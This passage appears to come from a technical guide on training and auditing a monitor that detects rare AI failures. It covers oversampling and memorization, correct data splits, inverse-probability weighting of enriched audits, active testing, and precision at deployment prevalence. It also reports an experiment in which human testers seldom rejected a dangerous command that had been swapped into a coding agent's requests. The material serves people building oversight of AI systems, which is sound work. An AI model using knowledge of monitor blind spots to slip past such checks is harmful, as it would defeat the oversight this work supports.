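An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, prove that resampling and reweighting give the same average update but different variance. If a class has share f in the data and target share a, its contribution to the variance grows with a²/f under reweighting and with a under resampling. For the 100 failures, f is about 0.001 and a is 0.5, so these factors are 250 and 0.5.

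They illustrate the consequence with a one-parameter model that has two local minima, at −1 and +1. The minimum at +1 is better, but it depends on a group that makes up 60% of the population and only 10% of the sample. At a learning rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started at 1.1 moved to −1 within a few steps, while a resampled run that started at 2.0 stayed near +1. Their stability conditions simplify to a limit on the learning rate. The limit is 2 for resampling and 2 divided by the importance weight for reweighting. Here the weight is 6, so the limit for reweighting is 0.33. A weight of 500 would lower it to 0.004.

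Larger batches average out some of this noise, but An and colleagues also found a difference in ordinary training. They trained a small network to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit, using 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. Over ten runs of five epochs each, the average AUC was 0.952 when the rare cases were copied, 0.931 when they were weighted and 0.928 with neither. The imbalance was mild, since using about eight copies of each rare case balances the classes, and AUC measures ranking, not calibration.

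Copying rare examples helps by changing the path that training takes. It does not help a network that trains until it fits every label, because copying an example does not move the maximum-margin boundary.

### Random copies lose precision

Many tools oversample by drawing failures at random with replacement, so some failures get more copies than others. Wang calculated the cost for logistic regression. He used every failure once and added a random number of extra copies, averaging λ per failure and following a Poisson distribution. If each case is then weighted to undo the oversampling, the variance of the coefficients is larger than without copies by a factor of

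((1 + λ)² + λ) / (1 + λ)².

| Average extra copies λ | Variance factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.09 |
| 999 | 1.001 |

The worst case is λ = 1, which raises the variance by 25% and the standard error by about 12%. At that setting, 37% of failures appear once, 37% twice and the rest three or more times, so some failures arbitrarily have several times the influence of others on the fit. The variance is multiplied by the average squared number of appearances divided by the square of the average number. If every failure appears exactly twice, this factor equals 1 and the variance does not rise. A developer who copies failures should therefore give each one the same number of copies.

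Wang also found that when failures are copied, the weighted fit is at least as precise as the unweighted fit with a corrected intercept, which is the reverse of his result for dropping non-failures.

His formula covers a model with few coefficients, which cannot store individual cases. It leaves out the main risk of copying in large networks.

### What memorization is and how researchers measure it

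A model memorizes an example when it fits or reproduces that example instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. Copying only the failures makes memorization an easy way to fit the training data. A monitor can label its entire training set correctly by recognizing the 100 repeated conversations and labeling everything else a non-failure, without learning anything that helps it detect new failures.

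For a classifier, the clearest sign is a gap between performance on the training failures and on failures it has not trained on. For models that generate text, researchers use several measures:

- The loss gap is the average loss on unseen examples minus the average loss on similar training examples.
- Membership inference tests whether some score can tell training examples from unseen ones.
- Extraction tests whether the model, given the start of a training example, produces the rest.

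*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measures extraction after every epoch of fine-tuning. It prompts the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training text and checks whether the model reproduces the next 20. *FictionalQA* (2025) trains on invented documents, which makes memorization easier to distinguish from guessing. Models could complete almost none of these documents before training, and almost none of the held-out ones afterwards.

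### Early evidence from repeated web text

Early research on repetition in language models studied accidental copies in the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two versions with duplicates removed, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one epoch of training, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original collection belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. For the other two models, the shares were 0.19% and 0.14%.

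Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often models reproduced passages that occurred different numbers of times in their training data. Models reproduced a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, whereas the ratio would be ten if output mirrored the data. Doubling the number of epochs only tripled the rate of reproduction. However, passages that recur on the web, such as advertisements, may be easier to memorize for other reasons, and this study did not control for that.

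In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) controlled the number of copies. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were copies of a small subset. The subset could be 1% of the total repeated ten times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times. They then measured loss on ordinary text that included none of the repeated data.

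Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, and little damage when there were only a few or a great many. For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times raised the loss almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model. The damage peaked as the loss on the repeated subset approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range the model can memorize the subset, but only by using a large part of its capacity. Larger models reached the damaging range after fewer repetitions.

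Repetition harmed some skills more than it harmed overall loss. With 3% repeated data, the models' ability to continue a passage that appeared several times in the prompt fell to that of a model a third of the size, while overall loss rose only to that of a model about 13% smaller. Fine-tuning on other data made the models forget the repeated text but did not bring them up to the level of models trained on unique text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) attributes such forgetting to updates from other training examples that counteract memorization, which is why sequences must be repeated many times to stay memorized.

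### Few examples repeated often in fine-tuning

Developers usually train a monitor by fine-tuning an existing model on a small dataset. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) come closest to this situation in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with its preceding text, into 75,000 other training examples. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters for three epochs, then tested whether each model could supply the address or number when given the preceding text.

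The number of copies a model needed before it reproduced many of the details varied widely. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of the details that had five copies, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with 20. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47% at five copies and 88% at ten. Gemma-3-1B stayed near zero up to ten copies and reached 62% at 50. VaultGemma-1B, whose original training limited the influence of any single text, reached 46% at 50.

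Different details had different numbers of copies, so Noor and colleagues checked that the details themselves did not explain the trend. They trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details with each number of copies:

| Copies | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details reproduced | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The 1,000 copies in the example at the start of this section are 20 times the largest number tested in this study. However, an email address is an arbitrary string that a model can only memorize, whereas failures share patterns that a model can learn. The study therefore shows how quickly a model can memorize, not how badly a monitor will do on new failures. Noor and colleagues also found that the usual statistical scores were poor at predicting which details a model would reproduce, with AUCs of 0.69 for the loss, 0.69 for a rank-based score and 0.54 for a recent membership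 test. A developer worried that a model will repeat private conversations has to test for that directly.

#### Repetition that helps

Memorization does not always hurt performance on new tasks. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many distinct examples those updates covered. The table gives the share of training tokens each model predicted correctly and its average accuracy on three difficult math and science tests.

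| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B, training tokens | Olmo3-7B, tests | Qwen3-4B, training tokens | Qwen3-4B, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Accuracy improved with repetition until the models had nearly memorized the training set. After that, Olmo3-7B's accuracy stayed level, while the smaller Qwen3-4B lost most of its gain. Part of the benefit came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32.

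This supports copying failures less than it seems to. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated every example equally often, so familiarity with an example gave no clue to its label. More distinct examples also helped at a fixed number of epochs when a strong teacher model wrote the solutions. Accuracy was 26.1% after 16 epochs on 400 examples and 35.5% after 16 epochs on 1,600, although the larger set also meant four times as many updates. With a weak teacher, the extra examples made almost no difference.

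### Copies in the test set

Memorization is hardest to notice when copies of the same failure appear in both the training and the test set. Suppose a monitor catches every failure it trained on and 60% of new ones. The developer makes 1,000 copies of each failure, then randomly assigns 80% of the data to training. Every failure in the test set also appears in the training set, so the measured sensitivity is 100%.

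Even one extra copy of each failure causes most of this error. The other copy of a test failure is then in the training set 80% of the time, so the measured sensitivity is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60%, or 92%. Lee and colleagues warn that overlap between training and test data favors models that overfit, so a developer who uses such a test to choose the number of copies will tend to choose too many.

Validation data can contain copies of training examples even without oversampling. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of the validation examples in C4, and 14.4% of those in a collection of news articles, had a near-duplicate in the training data. For Transformer-XL, a published language model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 10.1 on validation examples with near-duplicates in its training set and 23.6 on the others. Searching for identical text misses many of these pairs. For example,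 two flight advertisements in C4 differed only in the countries, cities, dates and number of flights per week. Lee and colleagues instead compared the overlap in short word sequences, then counted two texts as duplicates if their edit similarity was above 0.8.

The remedy is to split the data before copying anything, which many SMOTE studies also failed to do. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise advises removing duplicates before the split. For failures, the order is:

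1. Group each failure with its near-duplicates, its rewritten versions and other conversations that use the same template or jailbreak prompt.
2. Assign whole groups to the training, validation or test set.
3. Copy or rewrite failures in the training set only.

If thousands of users paste the same jailbreak prompt, those repeated failures are a real part of deployment. The developer can keep one copy of the prompt in the test set, record how many copies it stands for, and weight it by that number.

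### Limiting the damage

#### Capping the number of copies

With a cap of ten copies each, the 100 failures would make up 1,000 of 101,000 training examples, or about 1%. The developer can leave the classes unequal and lower the cutoff, or give each copy a weight of 100. This weighting gives the failures the same total influence as 1,000 copies of each, and each weighted update is a tenth as large as with weights alone.

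No single cap on repetition suits every model. In Noor and colleagues' test, ten copies over three epochs left Gemma-3-1B near zero but took Gemma-2-2B to 88%. When researchers repeat the whole training set, the best number of epochs can be high, such as 59 for a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repeated text keeps helping a model but adds an overfitting penalty that grows faster than the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. Both conditions apply to a large model trained on 100 failures.

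The model's progress during training is a better guide. Hernandez and colleagues suggest watching for the loss on the repeated data to approach zero, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when training accuracy levels off near 100%. The developer can also compare the model's failures on training examples with its failures on held-out ones, but if she holds out 20 of her 100 rare examples, a sensitivity of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

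Limiting the size of updates is less reliable. Noor and colleagues tried clipping, which caps the gradient from each example. At 20 copies, clipping cut the share of details that LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced from 95% to 39%, but at 50 copies the model reproduced all of them. For Gemma-3-1B at 50 copies, clipping raised the share from 62% to 83%. Combining clipping with random noise, a method known as differentially private training, stopped reproduction in all 9,600 tests. It also lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy from 81% to 47% on a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Limiting each example's influence is likely to make it harder to learn from 100 failures too.

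#### Rewriting the failures

A developer can replace exact copies with variants, for example by having a language model rephrase each failure ten times. The idea is that a model can't lower its loss by storing one fixed text and has to rely on what the versions share. There is little direct evidence that this works for rare failures, and research on duplicates gives some reason for caution. Variants that only swap names and dates resemble the flight advertisements and probably act as copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that removing duplicates reduces memorization but notes that no filter for such large collections can catch every near-copy.

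If one language model writes every variant of a failure and the non-failures come from real users, a monitor can learn to detect that model's style instead of the failure. Rewriting some of the non-failures with the same model mostly prevents this. The developer also has to check that each variant is still a failure, because a rephrased insult may no longer be insulting.

#### Collecting more failures or keeping fewer non-failures

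Ten versions each of 100 failures describe only 100 events. New failures add information that copies and variants can't, such as a kind of fabricated search that none of the original conversations contained. They also reduce repetition, since with 1,000 distinct failures she needs only 100 copies of each.

If new failures are too expensive, undersampling the non-failures has the same effect on the number of copies:

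| Non-failures kept | Copies of each failure for equal classes | Repetitions of each failure in three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 75 |
| 500 | 5 | 15 |

The developer doesn't have to make the classes equal in size. If she uses 2,500 non-failures and one copy of each failure, the ratio is 25 to 1, at which Wang's logistic regressions lost almost no precision. A large network may need more varied non-failures to avoid false alarms. She can add some variety by drawing a new random 2,500 in each epoch, which covers about 7,300 different non-failures in three epochs without extra copies of any failure.

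## Weighting an enriched test set back to deployment

A developer who has trained a monitor on an enriched sample still needs to know how well it will perform in deployment. If she drew her test cases at random within each class, the two class weights from the running example are enough. Many test sets combine more than two sampling rates, for instance every user complaint, half of the flagged conversations and 1 in 2,000 of the rest. Survey statisticians handle any such combination by weighting each case by one divided by its inclusion probability.

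### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

A conversation that had a 1 in 50 chance of entering the sample counts as 50 conversations. The rule takes its name from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. If N is the number of deployment conversations and q is a case's inclusion probability, the estimated average of some quantity y is

(1/N) × sum over the sampled cases of y/q.

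The formula gives the error rate if y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average loss if y is the model's loss on the case.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the plan could produce equals the true deployment average. The proof takes three steps:

1. Give every deployment conversation an indicator that is 1 if the conversation enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The estimate is then (1/N) times the sum, over all N conversations, of indicator × y/q.
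2. Only the indicators are random. Each one equals 1 with probability q, so its average value is q.
3. Each conversation therefore contributes q × y/q, or y, on average. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the deployment average.

The proof holds for any y, even if the selections are not independent of each other. It requires that the developer knows every q and that none of them is zero.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

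The Hájek estimator, also called self-normalized, replaces N with the sum of the weights:

(sum of y/q) / (sum of 1/q).

The sum of the weights estimates the pool size N, so this version also works when N is unknown. If the sampling plan fixes how many cases come from each group, the weights add up to exactly N and the two estimators agree. They differ when the sample size is random.

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps all 1,000 failures and keeps each of the 999,000 non-failures independently with probability 1/999. She expects 1,000 non-failures but gets 1,040. The monitor misses 100 failures and wrongly flags 52 non-failures. Its average loss is 0.8 on failures and 0.05 on non-failures.

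| | Deployment | Unweighted | Horvitz–Thompson | Hájek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Average loss | 0.051 | 0.418 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Failure rate | 0.100% | 49% | 0.100% | 0.096% |

The 40 extra non-failures raise the Horvitz–Thompson estimates of the error rate and the loss, because N stays fixed in the denominator. In the Hájek estimator, the extra cases raise both the numerator and the denominator. The Hájek estimator does worse for the failure rate, because the extra non-failures raise only its denominator.

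Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give a formula that covers both results. If cases enter the sample independently, the large-sample variance is 1/N times the average of

((1 − q)/q) × (y − λμ)²,

where μ is the true average and λ is 0 for Horvitz–Thompson and 1 for Hájek. The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator thus depends on how far the values lie from zero, and that of the Hájek estimator on how far they lie from their own average. Take a monitor that is right 95% of the time and a test set that includes each of a million conversations with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The standard error of its accuracy is 3.1 percentage points with Horvitz–Thompson and 0.7 points with Hájek. For its error rate, which is only one minus the accuracy, both give 0.7. A developer who uses Horvitz–Thompson should therefore estimate the error rate and subtract it from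 one.

Khan and Ugander also repeat the conventional advice to prefer Hájek when large values go with small inclusion probabilities. In an enriched sample, failures have large inclusion probabilities, which is why Horvitz–Thompson did better on the failure rate. Khan and Ugander's estimator chooses λ from the data, and they prove that its large-sample variance is never higher than that of either standard estimator. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the Hájek estimator is biased. The bias shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size but can be large if the weights and the outcomes are strongly related.

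Being unbiased does not make any single estimate reasonable. In *The Circus Example*, the statistician Debabrata Basu imagines a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner would weigh Sambo, an elephant of typical size, and multiply by 50. His statistician instead selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900. If the plan selects Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If it selects Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates are right on average and absurd every time. (The Hájek version multiplies by 50 whichever elephant comes up.)

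### Which scores need weights

As before, sensitivity, specificity and AUC carry over unweighted if selection was by label and random within each class. Any score that mixes the classes needs weights:

- accuracy and average loss
- precision
- calibration error, where the weights belong both in each bin's observed share of failures (as in the checked-source example) and in the average over bins
- average harm per conversation

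Suppose reviewers rate the harm in each conversation from 0 to 10, and failures average 6 while non-failures average 0. Average harm is 3 in the enriched sample, where half the conversations are failures, and 0.006 in deployment, where 0.1% are. The average of 6 per failure is the same in both, so it needs no weighting.

If selection ran through a classifier's flag, sensitivity and specificity need weights as well, and those weights can be very unequal.

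### An audit of flagged and unflagged conversations

Suppose a flagger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scans the running example's million conversations. It flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 9,990 non-failures, for a total of 10,890 conversations. The other 100 failures are among the 989,110 unflagged conversations. Reviewers label a random 500 of the flagged conversations and a random 500 of the unflagged ones.

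| | Conversations | Failures | Reviewed | Weight | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 500 | 21.8 | 41.3 |
| Unflagged | 989,110 | 100 | 500 | 1,978 | 0.05 |

The flagged half behaves well. Its 41 or so failures count about 22 each, which gives an estimate near 900 with a standard error of about 130. What the audit concludes about the whole pool depends almost entirely on whether reviewers come across one of the 100 missed failures:

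| Unflagged failures found | Chance | Estimated failures in the pool | Estimated sensitivity of the flagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 900 | 100% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 2,878 | 31% |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | 4,856 or more | 19% or less |

These estimates assume that the flagged half gives its average result. The expected estimate is 1,000, as the proof shows, but a typical audit gives 900 and about one in 20 gives nearly 2,900. The estimated sensitivity is therefore usually 100% and occasionally about 31%, while the true sensitivity is 90%.

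Moving labels between the groups helps only a little. The split that minimizes the variance is about 230 flagged and 770 unflagged conversations, which lowers the standard error of the total from about 464 to about 408. Reviewers would then find a missed failure in 7% of audits instead of 5%.

Reviewers' mistakes also have a large effect in the unflagged group. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as failures, they will make half a mistake on average among the 500, which adds about 990 failures that never happened to the estimate. Reviewers find so few failures in this group that a second reviewer can check each one with little extra work.

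### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how much unequal weights cost is the effective sample size of the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. For the audit, it is 1,000,000² / (500 × 21.8² + 500 × 1,978²), or about 511, which seems a modest loss from 1,000 labels.

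The formula uses only the weights, so it would give 511 whether the flagger had missed no failures or 10,000. It describes the precision of estimates of quantities unrelated to the weights. If Spanish conversations are equally common in both groups, the audit estimates their share about as well as a random sample of 511 would. Failures are concentrated in the flagged group, so the audit estimates their total as precisely as a random sample of about 4,650 would.

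Even that larger number is misleading. A random sample of 4,650 would contain four or five failures on average and none only 1% of the time, so its estimation errors would be spread fairly evenly. The audit's variance comes mostly from the rare case in which a failure is found in the group with weight 1,978, which raises the estimated count by 1,978. Publishing the number of failures found in each group next to that group's weight is more informative than publishing 511, because readers can then see that a group with no failures found has a weight of 1,978.

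### Confidence bounds when nothing turns up

The ordinary standard error fails here too, because it estimates the spread within each group from the sampled cases. In 95% of audits, all 500 cases sampled from the unflagged group are non-failures, so their estimated spread is zero. The formula then adds no uncertainty for that group and gives a 95% interval of roughly 640 to 1,160. This interval contains the true total of 1,000. But if the flagger had missed 500 failures instead of 100, the true total would be 1,400, reviewers would still find none of the missed failures in 78% of audits, and nearly all of those intervals would be too low to contain it. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't fix this, because no resample of 500 non-failures contains a failure.

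The developer can compute a valid confidence interval from the probability of finding no failures in the sample. If a share m of the unflagged conversations are failures, a random sample of 500 contains none with probability (1 − m)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once m exceeds 0.6%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flagger missed at most about 5,900 failures, or 0.6% of the 989,110 unflagged conversations. The rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n when a sample of n cases contains no failures, gives almost the same answer.

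To bound the total, she can split the 5% risk of error evenly between the two groups. At 97.5% confidence each, the upper limits are about 7,300 missed failures and 1,200 flagged ones, so with 95% confidence the pool contains at most about 8,500 failures, compared with a point estimate of 900. The bound is wide because the audit contains very little information about missed failures, and only labeling more unflagged cases can narrow it. If she labeled about 3,000 of them and found no failures, the upper limit on missed failures would fall to about 1,000 at 95% confidence.

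When reviewers find one unflagged failure, an exact binomial interval for the number of missed failures runs from about 50 to 11,000. The interval contains the true number, 100, but the point estimate of 1,978 is far too high.

### Trimming the weights

Survey organizations often cap their largest weights, which adds some bias but reduces variance. *Construction of Weights in Surveys* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2017) places this step, called weight trimming, last, after the corrections for nonresponse and known population totals.

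Suppose the developer caps the unflagged weight at 200 and keeps dividing by a million. Each unflagged find then adds 200 to the estimate instead of 1,978. The average estimate drops to 910, a bias of −90, but the standard error falls from 464 to about 140. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error, falls from 464 to about 165.

Trimming clearly succeeds on that measure, but the estimate now barely changes with the number of missed failures, which the unflagged reviews were supposed to capture. If the flagger had missed 1,000 failures, the true total would be 1,900 and the trimmed estimate would average about 1,000.

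Trimming can also cause the opposite error if the developer divides by the sum of the trimmed weights, which is only 110,890. The estimated failure rate then becomes 0.82%, eight times the true rate, because the cap has cut the total weight of the unflagged group, which is almost entirely harmless, to a tenth of what it was.

Kimura and Hino's survey describes a smoother alternative, the relative importance weight. It divides a case's deployment frequency by a mixture of its deployment and sample frequencies, in which deployment has share λ, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. (This λ is unrelated to Khan and Ugander's.) Relative weights have the same weakness as a cap when the most heavily weighted cases are the ones that matter. Trimming is safer for quantities like average response length, where the heavily weighted cases resemble the rest.

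### Letting a model choose what to label

Dividing the unflagged conversations into finer groups reduces the large weights on missed failures. Suppose a second model's scores identify 20,000 unflagged conversations that contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. The developer labels 250 flagged conversations, 250 of these suspicious ones and 500 of the remaining unflagged ones. Most of the missed failures now have a weight of 80 instead of 1,978, and the standard error of the total falls from 464 to about 283 with the same 1,000 labels.

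*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) takes this further by giving every case its own probability of selection. Cases are drawn one at a time. Before each draw, a *surrogate*, a model that predicts the true label, estimates the tested model's loss on each unlabelled case. The chance of drawing a case is proportional to its estimated loss. If these estimates were exactly right, loss divided by probability would be the same for every case, and a single label would be enough to calculate the tested model's average loss exactly.

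Because the probabilities change as the pool shrinks, the method needs slightly different weights. For the m-th of M draws from a pool of N, a case drawn with probability r gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) r) − 1).

There are N − m + 1 cases left at that point, so a uniform draw makes the last bracket zero and the weight 1. On the first of 1,000 draws from a million cases, a case drawn at 100 times the uniform rate gets a weight of about 0.01, and one drawn at a hundredth of the uniform rate gets about 100. The weighted average of the losses is unbiased.

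In Kossen and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing photographs), and about half as many on CIFAR-100. It did worse than random sampling in one case, where test cases were selected using the uncertainty of the network being tested, which had been trained on only 250 images. An overconfident network gives its high-confidence mistakes a low probability of selection, so they rarely enter the sample and carry very large weights when they do. Selecting test cases with a random forest instead fixed the problem. Failures that the flagger misses cause the same problem.

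Kossen and colleagues also keep every case's chance of being sampled above a minimum. For example, if 10% of the draws are uniform, no case can weigh more than about ten times what it would in a random sample. Unlike trimming, this limits the weights before sampling and adds no bias.

#### Language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text classification tasks, using up to 400 labels. The squared error of the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same reduction as collecting 50% more labels. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate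 worked well for a target ten times its size. The researchers could even choose cases by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, without the target's predictions on the whole pool.

Their method failed when they used the 70-billion-parameter surrogate to evaluate a target of the same size on movie reviews, because some of the reviews were mislabelled. Of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels, and the problem disappeared after the team removed the 136 reviews with the highest loss. The surrogate probably predicted a low loss on those reviews, so a mislabelled one had both a large loss and a large weight. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem.

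These results are encouraging for ordinary benchmarks, but none of the tasks had a very rare class. The rarest, hate speech, made up 11% of its dataset. Berrada and colleagues also propose a bootstrap estimate of the method's error. After 100 labels, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true error about 94% of the time in most runs. With rare failures, the bootstrap would again fail to account for any group in which no failures had been found.

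Predicted labels can also reduce the variance of the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an inexpensive model can label the entire pool. The method subtracts λ times a correction from each sampled case's true loss. The correction is the case's loss under its predicted label minus the average of such losses over the pool. It averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, however inaccurate the predicted labels are. If the correlation between the original estimate and the correction is ρ, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 36% of its original value. A λ that is too large increases the variance. When the original estimate and the correction have similar variances, λ = 1 helps only if ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 only if ρ is above 0.25.

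They tested the method on tabular data and images, where it estimated the loss more accurately than earlier methods and reached the intended confidence with fewer labels. In an audit of AI failures, a language model that grades conversations could supply the cheap labels. Their sampling rule uses the square root of the expected squared loss. For a plain failure count without cheap labels, this means drawing cases in proportion to the square root of their estimated chance of failure. A conversation with a 1% chance is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a 0.01% chance, instead of 100 times, which keeps the weights on unsuspected failures lower. However, the confidence intervals assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is far from true for an audit that expects to find 0.05 failures in its most heavily weighted group.

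## Precision and false alarms at deployment prevalence

In the audit example, the flagger caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of non-failures, but only 900 of the 10,890 cases it flagged were failures. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures, was 8.3%. On the balanced test set of 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures, its precision was 98.9%.

### The formula

A share π × sensitivity of all deployment conversations are failures that the monitor flags. A share (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) are non-failures that it flags. Therefore

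precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

In the example this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. The odds form is quicker to use:

odds that an alarm is real = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)].

The second bracket is 0.9/0.01, or 90. On the balanced set the first bracket is 1, so there are 90 real alarms for each false one. In deployment the first bracket is 1/999, so the ratio of real to false alarms is 90/999, or about 11 false alarms for each real one.

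The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of non-failures that the monitor flags. It equals 1 − specificity, which is 1% here. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 91.7% in deployment.

This is the precision of a monitor with 90% sensitivity at different prevalences:

| Prevalence | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
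|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

If failures become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since catching every failure would raise the flagger's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47.4%.

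The classic statement of this problem is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which uses the example of a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2%. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than would be acceptable on this network.

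### Reviewer hours

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation. Reviewing the flagger's 10,890 alarms would take about 545 hours and find 900 failures, or about 36 minutes per failure. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the alarms to 1,899, which would take about 95 hours to review, or about six minutes per failure.

Even with the first monitor, reviewers find failures about 83 times as fast as by reading random conversations, which would take 50 hours per failure. A precision of 8.3% is therefore good enough for collecting failures to study, but it would be a poor basis for suspending users automatically.

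The calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, argued that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that supports this concern, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. In each session, one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

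Anthropic ran this test to support replacing human approval with its own classifier, and the testers were not trained reviewers. They also saw one dangerous request among many safe ones, whereas one in 12 of the flagger's alarms is real. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of the 900 flagged failures, they would confirm 122, and their combined sensitivity with the flagger would be 12% instead of 90%.

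### Scores that move with prevalence

A developer can vary a monitor's cutoff and plot the results in two ways. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the AUC. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one cutoff.

Suppose the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for failures and non-failures, placed so that one cutoff gives 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Its scores are then:

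| Score | Balanced test set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.995 | 0.64 |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC carry over to deployment as before, while accuracy rises and precision and F1 collapse.

#### Which area to report

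A score that doesn't change with prevalence can still mislead. Suppose monitor A ranks 600 of the 1,000 failures above every non-failure and ranks the other 400 at random. Monitor B ranks every failure below the same 5% of non-failures and above the other 95%.

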